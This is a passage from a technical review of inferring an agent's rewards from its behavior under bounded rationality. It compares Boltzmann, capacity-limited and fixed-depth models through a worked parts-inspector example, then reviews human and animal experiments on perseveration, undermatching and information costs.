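U(s,a) − U(s,b) = λ ln [p(s|a)/p(s|b)]

The observer now needs only the contents of the two bins. Of the parts the inspector passed, 90% are sound, and of those it rejected, 10% are sound. The ratio of these shares is 9, so passing a sound part earns 0.455 × ln 9, or 1, more than rejecting it. For a cracked part the shares are reversed, so passing it earns 1 less than rejecting it.

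If the inspector really preferred passing parts, the mix of sound and cracked parts in each bin would change. Suppose it earned an extra 0.2 for every part it passed. It would then pass 77% of the cracked parts. About 84% of the passed parts would be sound and 94% of the rejected parts would be cracked, so the formula would return differences of 1.2 and −0.8, which both correctly include the extra 0.2.

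### What stays open

Multiplying every reward and λ by the same number leaves behavior unchanged, so an observer can infer rewards only in units of λ. An agent that cares a lot but finds information hard to process can behave exactly like one that cares little and processes information easily. Knowing one difference in reward is enough to fix the scale. If the observer knows that a correct decision earns the inspector 1 more than a mistake, the 9-to-1 ratio in the bins gives λ = 1/ln 9.

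Adding the same bonus to every action in a state also doesn't change the agent's choices. For example, the inspector might enjoy handling sound parts more than cracked ones, but an observer couldn't tell this from whether it passes or rejects them.

An action that the agent never takes yields only an inequality. Suppose the inspector could also set a part aside for a colleague, for a reward *u* that doesn't depend on the part's condition, and it never does. A Boltzmann observer needs a reward of minus infinity to explain this, since the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Under the adapted-default model, the condition for unused actions is

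Σ_s p(s) exp(u/λ)/Z(s) ≤ 1

Z is 8 for sound parts and 2 for cracked ones, so the left side is 0.2 exp(u/λ), and *u* can be at most 0.73. Any lower value fits equally well, so the observer can't tell whether setting parts aside is nearly as good as deciding or far worse. If the default is frozen and gives the action no probability, the observer can't infer even this upper bound, because the agent would avoid the action however good it was.

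An inspector that passes every part is an extreme case of this. Its record only bounds the reward for rejecting. The inspector may be indifferent to cracks, or it may want to catch them but have a λ above 0.72. State-insensitive behavior makes the capacity-limited model relevant, but an observer can infer almost nothing from behavior that is completely insensitive to the state.

Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. The inspector rejects one sound part in 64, so a record of 64 sound parts has a 37% chance of containing no rejections. If it contains none, the estimated difference in reward is infinite.

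### Agents that are still learning

Perfect behavior also reveals little about rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who watches an agent that is still learning which actions earn the most reward. In one version the agent is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward it loses per step, compared with the best policy in hindsight, shrinks to zero. The paper proves that in general such a learner reveals its preferred action in each state and nothing more about its rewards. The proof uses a learner that takes the same action every time. This learner has no regret if that action earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but also if all actions earn the same. Any guess the observer makes about the rewards is badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and further observation doesn't reduce the error.

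In the other version, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and its estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer knows β, the inverse of the temperature, and estimates the rewards, up to a constant, as 1/β times the logarithm of the action frequencies. The observer's average error per step then shrinks toward zero. This works because the learner makes mistakes, and how often it takes the second-best action shows how close that action comes to the best. The paper's bound on the error grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest action, so rarely used actions weaken the guarantee here too. The paper offers only conjectures about whether an observer can achieve a similar guarantee when the error is measured as the divergence between predicted and true choice probabilities.

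These guarantees depend on the learner being a Boltzmann agent. If the observer applied the same method to the inspector with the right value of β, the estimates would converge to differences of 1.89 and −0.11, and more data would only make them more precise. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture bounded rationality and leaves other learners to future work.

Learning also complicates the capacity-limited reading, because a default takes time to adapt. Suppose half the parts start coming out cracked, and the inspector keeps its old default for half of the recorded period before switching to the new one. An observer who pools the whole record and treats the average action frequencies as the default infers differences of 1.08 and −0.65. These estimates again include part of the false preference for passing, because for half the period the inspector used a different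 default from the one the observer subtracted.

### Interventions that separate the models

If the agent sometimes takes each action in every state, both models can exactly reproduce any record of its behavior in a single environment. The adapted-default model does so with rewards λ ln(π(a|s)/p(a)), and the Boltzmann model does so with rewards T ln π(a|s). Their predictions differ only when the observer uses rewards inferred in one situation to predict behavior in another.

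The table does this for the inspector. The Boltzmann column uses the inferred differences of 1.89 and −0.11, and the two capacity-limited columns use the true differences. The fixed-depth planner also has the true rewards and looks up to two parts ahead.

| Share of cracked parts passed | Adapted default | Frozen default | Boltzmann | Fixed-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 44% | 44% | 44% | 0% |
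| Half of all parts cracked | 10% | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| Stakes doubled | 5% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Second reject button | 44% | 44% | 28% | 0% |
| Pay arrives three parts later | 80% | 59% | 45% | No preference |

The fixed-depth planner is wrong from the first row, because any agent that looks at least one step ahead can easily make a decision about one part. Adding noise to its choices makes it a Boltzmann agent in every row except the last.

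The new mix of parts separates an adapted default from a frozen one more than any other change in the table. An adapted default stops leaning toward passing when cracks are common, while the frozen-default and Boltzmann models predict no change. The observer can also check the inferred rewards, since the bins should still be 90% correct once the inspector has had time to adjust to the new mix.

Doubling the stakes distinguishes a habit from a liking, because a stronger incentive overcomes a habit but strengthens everything the agent cares about, including its likings. A factory could double the stakes by first ignoring a random half of the inspector's decisions and then acting on all of them. The Boltzmann observer expects the inspector to keep passing 38% of cracked parts, because the liking for passing that the observer inferred has doubled too. The method of raising the stakes matters,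 because if the factory doubles only the pay for correct decisions, an inspector that likes pressing the pass button for its own sake likes it no more than before. Its predicted rate is then 8%, the same as with a frozen default, as the cancellation of the g terms requires. An adapted default gives a rate of 5%, and distinguishing it from a frozen one would take several hundred cracked parts.

Adding a second reject button, like adding the duplicate bin, doesn't change the adapted-default inspector's totals, but the Boltzmann model predicts that the inspector will pass 28% of cracked parts instead of 44%. With a frozen default, the prediction depends on how much default probability the observer gives the new button. The table assumes that the two buttons split the old button's share. If the new button instead gets as much as the old one had, the frozen-default model also predicts 28%. A Boltzmann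 observer can avoid the wrong prediction by counting the two buttons as one action, but must already know that the agent regards them as equivalent.

Delaying the pay tests the fixed-depth model. Suppose the inspector values pay 10% less for each part it has to wait. With a delay of one part, the adapted-default inspector passes 54% of cracked parts. This rises to 67%, 80% and 94% with delays of two, three and four parts, and with a delay of five it stops looking and passes everything. The fixed-depth planner makes no errors with a delay of up to two parts. With a delay of three, it sees no difference between passing and rejecting, so its choice no longer depends on the part's condition. The way errors change with the delay can therefore help distinguish a planning horizon, which produces a sudden change, from a limit on information, which produces a steady drift toward the default.

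### A test that leaves the cost of information open

All of these calculations assume that λ multiplies mutual information, an assumption that the prime-number and X-ray inspections called into question. Economists have a test that doesn't need this assumption, but it requires records of both the state and the action. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that standard choice data don't separate utilities from perception. For example, a shopper who buys the more expensive of two identical products may prefer it or may not have noticed the price.

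When the data include the state, Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, characterized every pattern of mistakes that an agent could make while gathering information optimally, without assuming a particular cost of information. The agent faces several decision problems with the same mix of states and the same cost of information but different rewards. Its choices fit the theory if and only if some rewards and costs satisfy two sets of inequalities.

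The "no improving action switches" condition applies within each problem. Look at all the occasions on which the agent chose action *a*. No other action, substituted on every one of those occasions, may earn more on average:

Σ_s p(s|a) U(s,a) ≥ Σ_s p(s|a) U(s,b) for every *b*

The inspector meets this condition, since 90% of the parts it passes are sound.

The "no improving attention cycles" condition compares problems. Let G(m,l) be the most that the agent could earn in problem *m* using the information it gathered in problem *l*, and let z_m be the cost of the information it gathered in problem *m*. Then for every pair of problems,

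G(m,m) − z_m ≥ G(m,l) − z_l

If this condition fails, the agent would have done better in problem *m* by paying attention as it did in problem *l*. The name comes from an equivalent version without the costs, in which reassigning attention around a cycle of problems cannot raise the total reward.

Suppose the inspector earns 1 per correct decision at first and 2 later, and the observer knows both amounts. With an adapted default, it is right 90% of the time at the lower pay and 98.8% at the higher. At the lower pay, the more accurate information would have earned it 0.088 more per decision, so the extra information must cost at least that much. At the higher pay, the more accurate information earns it 0.176 more, so the extra information can cost at most that much. The extra cost must therefore lie between 0.088 and 0.176, and the true figure, λ times the additional mutual information, is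 0.118. An inspector that was right 90% of the time at the lower pay and 85% at the higher would fail the test, because its choice at the lower pay would imply that the extra information costs at most 0.05, while its choice at the higher pay would imply that it costs at least 0.10.

This example also shows why the test returns a set of answers. Each inequality limits the cost from only one side, and every pair of reward and cost that satisfies all the inequalities explains the record equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats the test as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and points out that it requires at least two decision problems. With only one, the observer has no other attention strategy to compare with the agent's, and any information cost passes the test.

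The set can be very large. Krishnamurthy explains that an observer who knows the rewards can recover information costs, and one who knows the costs can recover rewards. An observer who knows neither learns little, because a constant reward with free information satisfies every inequality. Requiring each inequality to hold by some margin rules out the constant reward, but the observer picks the margin, so this only adds another assumption. The theorem also assumes the choice probabilities are known exactly, which would take infinitely many trials, so with real data the observer has to allow for sampling error.

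Passing the test is weak evidence for the capacity-limited model, because a Boltzmann inspector with the true rewards passes it too. That inspector is also right 90% of the time at the lower pay and 98.8% at the higher. It fails the test when cracks are rare enough. If 5% of parts were cracked, then at the lower pay it would reject 95 sound parts and 45 cracked ones out of every thousand, so it would earn more by accepting every part it rejects. An agent that uses its information sensibly, such as the adapted-default inspector, would never reject parts at a loss like this. To tell the two models apart with this test, an observer therefore needs to know the rewards and to have data where one state is much more common than the other.

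The general test also works when the information cost isn't measured in bits. Krishnamurthy shows that the same inequalities apply to an agent that takes one noisy measurement after another and decides when to stop. The information cost is then the expected total cost of continuing, and the observer doesn't need to know when the agent stopped. An inspector who has to spend an hour X-raying each part fits this description. The cost must stay the same while the rewards change, so the observer can vary the pay for X-ray inspection but can't pool decisions from X-ray inspection with decisions from visual inspection.

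### Rewards in sequential problems

When actions affect later states, the inverse formula recovers differences in value, Q, and the observer has to work back to the reward. With a known frozen default and known transition probabilities,

U(s,a) = λ ln(π(a|s)/d(a)) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V is the agent's net value for each state, which the observer can't see. Any choice of V gives a reward that explains the behavior perfectly, so the observer is missing one number per state. Adding the discounted future value to U gives Q(s,a) = λ ln(π(a|s)/d(a)) + V(s). Substituting this Q into the choice formula gives back the observed policy, and substituting it into the equation for V gives back the chosen V.

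Suppose again that passing a cracked part damages the machine. An observer who sets V to zero attributes all of the inspector's reluctance to an immediate dislike of passing cracked parts. With another choice of V, the observer attributes some of it to the consequences of the damage. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as the machine stays the same, but different behavior on a new machine that cracked parts can't damage.

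Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, look for all the rewards that fit a limited agent's behavior in concave-utility reinforcement learning. They describe behavior by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its reward. In concave-utility reinforcement learning, it maximizes a concave function of the shares, so a blend of two behaviors always scores at least the average of their scores. For example, the agent may maximize reward minus λ times the KL divergence of its behavior from a prior behavior.

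In their example, a ship's captain chooses among three ports worth 10, 5 and 1. Shark-infested waters are worth −100, and the direct route to the best port passes close to them. The captain knows that mental overload makes mistakes likely, and so takes a wider, noisier path to the port worth 5. An observer who assumes optimal behavior can never find the captain's real reward, even with unlimited data, because an optimal agent with that reward would have gone to the best port. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning therefore excludes the real reward from the set it considers feasible. The same thing happens with the inspector, who sometimes passes and sometimes rejects cracked parts. An optimal agent would do this only if the two choices were equally good, so the observer would conclude that the inspector doesn't care which parts it passes.

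Çelikok and his coauthors replace this set with one based on an imagined large population of identical agents, in which the reward for an action depends on how common that action is. A reward function belongs to the new set if no agent could gain by behaving differently from the rest. For the inspector, the adjusted reward is U(s,a) − λ ln(π(a|s)/d(a)), which falls as an action becomes more common relative to the default d. Passing a cracked part is then worth 0 + 0.32 = 0.32, and rejecting it is worth 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. No inspector gains by switching, so the true reward is in the set. The zero reward is in the set too, and the paper has to restrict the form of the reward functions before it can compute anything. It proves results about the set but runs no experiments, and it gives no guarantee for a finite record of behavior.

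The information-limited agent in this paper has a fixed prior. The paper doesn't treat a prior that adapts to the agent's behavior, and its theorem doesn't fully extend to that case, because negative mutual information isn't a concave function of the occupancy measure. For example, an inspector that sees only sound parts and always passes them has a policy complexity (the mutual information between states and actions) of zero, and so does one that sees only cracked parts and always rejects them. An inspector that sees both kinds equally often and judges them all correctly has a policy complexity of 0.69 nats. Its negative mutual information is therefore below the average for the first two inspectors, whereas a concave function would give at least that average.

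This problem goes away when the agent's actions can't affect how often each state occurs, since mutual information is a convex function of the policy for a fixed mix of states. The theorem then also covers an adapted default, including the inspector's original job. When actions do affect the mix, the true reward still passes the population test, but other rewards may pass too, even if the agent could have done better under them with a very different policy.

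### Why the data cannot choose the model alone

Each of the methods above assumes something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot learn both this and the rewards from the agent's behavior, however much data it has. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and looks for a reward function and planner that together produce it.

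Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy, so every reward function is compatible with that policy. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows everything the agent would do. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever a machine does to help the agent, some reward function compatible with the policy makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

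In other problems with too many possible explanations, researchers prefer the simplest one, but simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that generates the reward and planner, and find three absurd pairs close to the minimum:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does
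- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does

A short program can build each of these from the policy, and any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy. A realistic pair probably requires more information. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and an account of their rationality would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra complexity but don't prove it. They also concede that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that the realistic pair could be the shortest in a contrived language.

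The result about signs doesn't depend on that argument. If a planner and a reward explain the behavior, so do the opposite planner and the negative of the reward, and the two descriptions are almost equally long. In the inverse formula, changing the sign of λ changes the sign of every inferred difference in reward and leaves the policy the same. The inspector could be an agent that wants to ship cracked parts and is systematically bad at getting what it wants. This reading predicts the right behavior in every row of the intervention table.

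Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that behavior can't supply. The capacity-limited model makes such assumptions by fixing everything about the planner except the value of λ. Setting λ above zero means the agent takes an action more often in states where that action is better for the agent, which few people would dispute for an inspector at work. Keeping the default the same in every state matters just as much. If it could vary with the state, the observer could set it equal to the observed policy and the reward to zero, which is the first pair in the list.

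The assumption most open to dispute is that the default is a habit and doesn't reflect what the agent values. An observer who subtracts the default assumes that the inspector's general leaning toward passing parts comes from limited attention. If the default is adapted, the observer can partly test this by changing the share of cracked parts and seeing whether the leaning changes too. If the default is frozen, the leaning could be a preference, and the observer needs other evidence, such as a record of how the agent acquired it.

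## Laboratory experiments on people and animals

An experimenter who pays people for correct answers already knows most of their reward function. Participants may also want to finish early or avoid effort, but few will prefer a wrong answer for its own sake, so their errors can be used to test the observation model. The test can distinguish the capacity-limited model from the Boltzmann model only if some responses are more common than others, because the two models are identical when the default is uniform.

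### Repeating earlier choices

People and animals tend to repeat actions they have taken often, even when other actions give more reward. Psychologists call this perseveration, and the Boltzmann model can't produce it. In *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, Gershman (2020) attributes perseveration to a default policy adapted to how often the agent takes each action.

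He fitted people's choices with a formula that contains both models:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a) + τ ln P(a))

P(a) is how often the person has recently chosen action *a*, and β and τ are fitted to each person's data. The formula is the Boltzmann model when τ is 0 and the capacity-limited model with an adapted default when τ is 1.

The first data set came from 91 people who learned by trial and error which response went with each of three or six pictures. The second came from 1,000 players of an online game called Ebb and Flow, who watched leaves drift across a screen and reported either which way the leaves moved or which way they pointed. The median player completed 2,735 trials. The estimated τ was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the people in the first set and 96% in the second, so very few of them chose like Boltzmann agents. A statistical comparison also favored fixing τ at 1 for everyone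 over fitting it separately for each person.

However, Gershman measured P(a) over only the last five trials, whereas the theory concerns overall action frequencies. A tendency to press the same key again would also produce a positive τ. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) adds that past choices can lead people to alternate regularly between responses, which a default cannot explain.

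Gershman also compared each person's average reward with the highest reward attainable at that person's policy complexity. The two correlated at 0.91 in the first data set and 0.96 in the second. These correlations are weaker evidence for a default than they appear, because the Boltzmann policy also earns the highest reward attainable at its complexity when every response is correct equally often. The distance from the frontier also depends on how researchers estimate mutual information from limited trials. Gershman had to choose a setting for his estimator, and larger values placed some people above the frontier, which is impossible. The people with the lowest policy complexity fell furthest below it, and he could not tell whether they were optimizing badly or following a simple rule of thumb.

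Perseveration in mice may have another source. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) fitted a model that gives separate weights to seeking reward and to repeating past choices, and simulated it with different amounts of repetition. Among these simulations, the simulated mice earned the most when they repeated themselves about as much as the real mice did. They earned even more when they also put more weight on reward and updated their estimates more slowly, but with those settings repetition no longer helped, so perseveration here makes up for poor learning. A capacity limit could still explain why the mice did not use the better settings, because weighting reward more heavily makes choices depend more on the situation, and the simulation did not penalize that.

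### More pictures to remember

People make more errors when they learn responses to more pictures at once. Psychologists call this the set-size effect and usually attribute it to limited working memory. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning*, a conference talk, proposes instead that learners trade off performance against policy complexity.

Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, reanalyzed an experiment with 49 patients (44 with schizophrenia and 5 with schizoaffective disorder) and 36 healthy controls. On each trial, participants saw a picture, pressed one of three keys, and learned whether it was the one correct key for that picture. Each of the 13 blocks used two to six pictures.

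The patients had lower policy complexity than the controls. Both groups earned less than the frontier allows, and the shortfall was larger for patients and for larger sets. But a single curve relating reward to policy complexity fit both groups better than two separate curves did, so a patient and a control with the same policy complexity earned about the same reward.

The researchers also fitted a learning model that subtracts the information penalty from each reward, and it fitted much worse without the penalty. This supports a penalty for departing from some default, but the task barely tests which default. The estimated default stayed close to uniform for most participants, so the fitted learner closely resembles the Boltzmann model.

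The fitted β was lower for patients, so their choices responded less to reward. Gershman and Lai point out that this could reflect a preference rather than an impairment, in which case doctors would have less reason to try to change it. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, because an observer can recover rewards only in units of λ.

Gershman and Lai found that average policy complexity did not rise or fall steadily with the number of pictures. They infer that the set-size effect arises because people spread a fixed capacity over more pictures and so know less about each one. But if each of the three keys is correct for equally many pictures, perfect performance requires mutual information of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, between pictures and keys, whether there are three pictures or six. The frontier is the same in both cases, so a person with a fixed policy complexity should be right equally often.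 Policy complexity doesn't measure the added difficulty of remembering six pairings instead of three. Participants did worse with larger sets, and the fitted model could not reproduce their growing shortfall. It also learned more slowly than they did.

The same data could not distinguish a fixed cap on information from a fixed penalty per unit of information. Under a cap, β has to change with the size of the set, but for these sets it would have changed by only about 0.04.

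### Building a default on purpose

The best way to test for a default is to create one. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* did this with 200 online participants, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Each participant did three tasks, each with a control block and a block with one change. The table lists the changes and the choices that reveal a default. Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

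| Change from the control block | Revealing choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One picture appears on 60% of trials instead of a third | Which wrong key people press for the two rarer pictures, when both wrong keys pay equally | They favor the common picture's key (*d* = 0.25 and 0.15) |
| One key always pays for all three pictures, and two pictures also have a second key that always pays | Which of the two paying keys people press | They favor the shared key (*d* = 0.31 and 0.34) |
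| The time limit falls from 2 seconds to 1 | Whether people press the key that is right for two pictures when they see the third | They press it more often (*d* = 0.32) |

A Boltzmann agent would split its choices equally between the two keys in each of the first two rows, as would an agent with a separate working-memory store, the other alternative model the experimenters simulated. The preference disappeared in the control blocks of these two tasks, where no key was correct more often than the others. These results favor a default over plain noise, and the experimenters chose the pictures and rewards in advance to produce them.

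The time-limit result is harder to interpret because the favored key was also the second-best key for the third picture, so a Boltzmann agent with a higher temperature would press it more often too. The experimenters fitted each rival model with one set of parameters for all three tasks, so these models could not adjust to a deadline. With a separate temperature for each time limit, the Boltzmann model could explain the drop in reward. But it would also predict more second-best choices for the other two pictures, where the second-best key was not a common one, and people showed no such increase.

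However, the exact model does not fit the second task well. A participant who pressed the shared key on every trial would have earned every reward while ignoring the pictures. If using information carries any penalty, that is the only optimal policy. Participants had only slightly lower policy complexity than in the control block (*d* = 0.20), and many continued to use different keys. Learning probably explains this, since a person who has found one rewarded key for each picture has little reason to look for another. The default influenced people's choices much less than the theory predicts for a perfectly adapted agent.

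The preference for the common key could also come from a mistaken belief about its value. That key paid most often overall, so a person who had half forgotten a picture might press it because they believed that it usually paid. A capacity-limited agent, by contrast, knows the key's value but doesn't use it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make people press a key often without making it pay more.

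In a separate reanalysis of data from 40 people, when several pictures in a block shared a correct key, people's mistakes favored that key at every set size, not only with three pictures. The bias grew slightly with set size, though not steadily.

Policy complexity was fairly stable within a person. Its correlations between tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.57, and its average in the control blocks was about the same in all three tasks. An observer could therefore apply an estimate of a person's limit from one such task to another with modest confidence. However, the tasks were very similar, and the experimenters could not tell whether the estimate reflects a person's capacity or how hard the person chose to try.

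### Deadlines and response times

If people choose by reading a code for the right action one bit at a time, choices that use more information should take longer. In all three tasks, people with higher policy complexity responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The Boltzmann and working-memory models predicted the opposite. Some of this correlation may come from effort, since a person who rushes through the experiment will respond quickly and pay little attention to the pictures. The shorter deadline, which lowered policy complexity by half a standard deviation, is better evidence because the experimenters imposed it.

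In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025), 75 participants saw one of six pictures on each trial and pressed one of seven keys. Six of the keys were each correct for one picture. The seventh was a safe key that gave a small reward of 0.2 for any picture. Participants had 2 seconds, 1 second or half a second to respond, and lost 1 if they were late.

People chose the safe key much more often when they had less time, and its share of choices rose by about 0.31 for each second taken off the deadline. Noise alone cannot explain this, because if the correct key gives a reward of 1 and the other wrong keys give nothing, a Boltzmann agent presses the safe key on at most about one trial in seven, whatever its temperature. Policy complexity also fell as deadlines got shorter, and each extra bit was associated with a response about 0.27 seconds slower.

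But the exact capacity-limited model doesn't predict this pattern either. With the same payoffs, an optimal agent uses the safe key only if its choices carry less than about 0.02 bits. Above that, it does better to know a little about all six pictures and guess. People seem instead to learn a few pictures well and press the safe key for the rest. A person who does this and knows two pictures perfectly earns 0.47 per trial, while an optimal agent with the same policy complexity would earn 0.76.

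The experimenters explain the gap by proposing that people are also limited in how many actions they consider. Most participants earned less than the frontier for all seven keys allows, but came closer to the frontier for the number of keys they used. Participants with more time used more keys and had higher policy complexity, and these two measures correlated at 0.67. An observer who assumed only a limit on mutual information would misjudge these people, because they act as if the keys they don't consider were unavailable. Thirteen participants earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys almost regardless of the picture, as a Boltzmann agent with a high temperature would.

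*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) tested the version of the model in which the default is a prior that the agent brings to the decision. Ortega and Stocker gave people combinatorial puzzles to solve under different time limits and fitted the exponential formula to their answers. The less time people had, the more they relied on choice patterns they had already learned. Solving a puzzle takes computation as well as perception, so the result suggests that the formula can describe people who run out of time to think, even if their limit is not the information that the formula measures.

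### Choices that lag behind rewards

Animals often divide their choices among several options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, so an option that provides 90% of the rewards gets 90% of the choices. Psychologists call this the matching law. Researchers first saw it in pigeons and later, according to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025), in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* (2015) explains that matching appears consistently in one type of reward schedule, where a reward becomes available at an option after some interval and stays there until the animal collects it. Under this schedule, an animal can get more rewards by occasionally visiting even a poor option.

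Most animals fall short of perfect matching. They choose the richer option less often than the law predicts, which is called undermatching. Researchers measure it with a sensitivity *s*:

choices of A / choices of B = bias × (rewards from A / rewards from B)^s

Perfect matching means that the sensitivity, *s*, is 1. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia* (2014), people chose between two decks of cards whose payoffs changed from block to block. Sensitivity was 0.37 for healthy controls, 0.32 for patients with less severe psychosis and 0.31 for patients with more severe psychosis. With a sensitivity of 0.37 and no bias, a person who gets 90% of their rewards from one deck chooses it only 69% of the time.

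Bari and Gershman (2023), in *Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression*, attribute this to a limit on how much information an animal's choices can carry about the state. The same argument appears in the conference talk *Policy compression*. The state is the current block, and the richer option varies between blocks. An animal whose choices carry little information about the block behaves similarly in all of them, so its choices in each block lie closer to its overall average. Bari and Gershman prove that a capacity-limited agent can match or undermatch but never overmatch, and overmatching is rare in practice. They also confirmed in mice a prediction about which conditions make undermatching worse.

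Undermatching alone can't show whether an animal is pulled toward a default or choosing noisily. If each option is the richer one in half the blocks, the animal's average choice is an even split, and noise moves a Boltzmann agent toward the same split. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists two other possible causes, that the animal may not notice which option is better or that it may credit a reward to the wrong choice. A better test would make one option richer in most blocks. A capacity-limited animal should lag furthest behind in the rare blocks where the other option is richer, while a Boltzmann animal should lag equally in both kinds of block.

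Studies of the brain offer some indirect support. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* reports that mice in a perceptual task performed nearly as well as their policy complexity allowed. When policy complexity was higher, their dopamine neurons responded less to rewards, as they would if the brain subtracted an information penalty from each reward. In *A subcortical basis for policy compression*, Tesmer, Polania and Burdakov are looking for the mechanism in mice that forage freely among several sites.

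### Testing the price of information

Psychologists have mostly compared a default with no default. Economists have tested whether λ multiplies mutual information, which they call the Shannon cost. Dean and Neligh (2023) ran the most direct tests in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed people a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them for choosing the action that suited the mix of colors, so people could be more accurate if they looked more carefully. They varied the rewards, how often each state occurred, and how similar the states were.

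People became more accurate when accuracy paid more, as the general theory of costly attention predicts. They also adjusted to how common each state was, as an agent with an adapted default would, but a Boltzmann agent with the same rewards would not. The results were consistent with the general theory, but two specific predictions of the Shannon cost failed.

With two equally common states, the Shannon cost implies that the log odds of being right are proportional to the reward. The accuracy of Dean and Neligh's participants rose more slowly with reward than this predicts.

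The second failure concerns similar states. In the capacity-limited formula, the state affects behavior only through its rewards. A person who has to say which color is in the majority should then be equally accurate with 51 red balls and with 80, because the same answer earns the same reward on both screens. People actually make more mistakes when the colors are nearly balanced. This problem did not show up in the psychologists' experiments because participants could easily tell the pictures apart.

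Both failures would mislead an observer who inferred rewards with the Shannon cost. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on easy screens and 60% on hard ones, with equal pay for both. The inverse formula gives rewards of λ ln 9 and λ ln 1.5, so the observer would conclude that the person cares more than five times as much about getting the easy screens right.

### Costs that generalize Shannon's

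One response is to keep the general theory but change the information cost. A generalized Shannon cost fits Dean and Neligh's data best. It allows a more flexible response to rewards and makes some states harder to distinguish than others. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2021) builds in the second feature by making neighboring states more costly to tell apart than distant ones.

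Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared several ways of turning policy complexity into a mental cost to explain how people respond to rewards. A cost proportional to the square of policy complexity fit people's behavior best. Under this cost, each additional bit adds more than the one before, whereas under the Shannon cost every bit adds the same amount.

A quadratic cost slows the rise in accuracy in the direction that Dean and Neligh found. Suppose that half the inspector's parts are cracked, and that an inspector with a quadratic cost is also 90% correct at a pay of 1. The price of a little more information is then proportional to how much the inspector already uses, and its accuracy changes as follows:

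| Pay for a correct decision | Shannon cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 84% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 95.8% |

An observer who knew λ from the middle row and assumed the Shannon cost would infer that the doubled pay was worth only 1.4 to the quadratic inspector. The correction for the default still works, because a cost that depends only on policy complexity gives the same exponential formula within any one environment. Only the effective λ changes with the stakes, so an observer can use the Shannon formula within one environment and estimate λ again in the next.

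Inferring rewards is harder when the information cost depends on how similar the states are, because no single λ then applies to every state. The observer has to know which states the agent finds similar. That is possible for colored balls, but much harder for the situations a driver or a language model encounters.

Another defense of the Shannon cost is to redefine the state. If a person's eyes give a blurred count of the balls, that count can serve as the state, and the person's later processing may still follow the Shannon cost. The observer then needs a separate model of the person's eyesight.

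More flexible cost functions can also fit more patterns of choice, so they are very hard to reject with data from one environment, as Fosgerau and colleagues' proof implies. Researchers can properly test a generalized cost only by estimating it from one set of rewards and states and using it to predict choices in another.

### Planning ahead

None of these experiments tested the fixed-depth model. In the picture and ball tasks, a response had no effect on what came next, so the length of the planning horizon made no difference. A fixed-depth planner with added noise would have been a Boltzmann agent in those tasks, and the results on defaults are already evidence against the Boltzmann model.

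The matching experiments come closer, because rewards wait at an option until the animal returns, so a choice now changes what will be there later. But the studies of undermatching varied the payoffs, not how far ahead planning would help. A proper comparison would give people a task with delayed pay like the inspector's, vary the number of steps before consequences arrive, and keep one response more common than the others.

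## Reward recovery from simulated agents and field records

An observer who has only a record of past behavior can't double an agent's pay or change the mix of states it faces, and usually doesn't know its reward. Four studies have inferred rewards from such records. Some records come from simulated agents, whose rewards and limits the researchers chose, so they can check whether the inference is correct. Others come from doctors, YouTube users and chess players.

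### Three prices on information

Jarrett and colleagues call their method inverse bounded rational control. A doctor, for example, may have to decide from unreliable tests whether a patient is ill. She has a belief *z*, which gives a probability to each possible state, and she updates it by Bayes' rule after each test. She is also unsure how accurate the tests are, so she has a neutral distribution over models of her environment that differ in test accuracy.

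Each of the method's three penalties is a KL divergence averaged over the beliefs the agent passes through, and each has its own price.

| Penalty | What the divergence compares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Decision complexity | Action probabilities at the current belief, and a default | α |
| Specification complexity | The model of the environment the agent relies on, and its neutral distribution | β |
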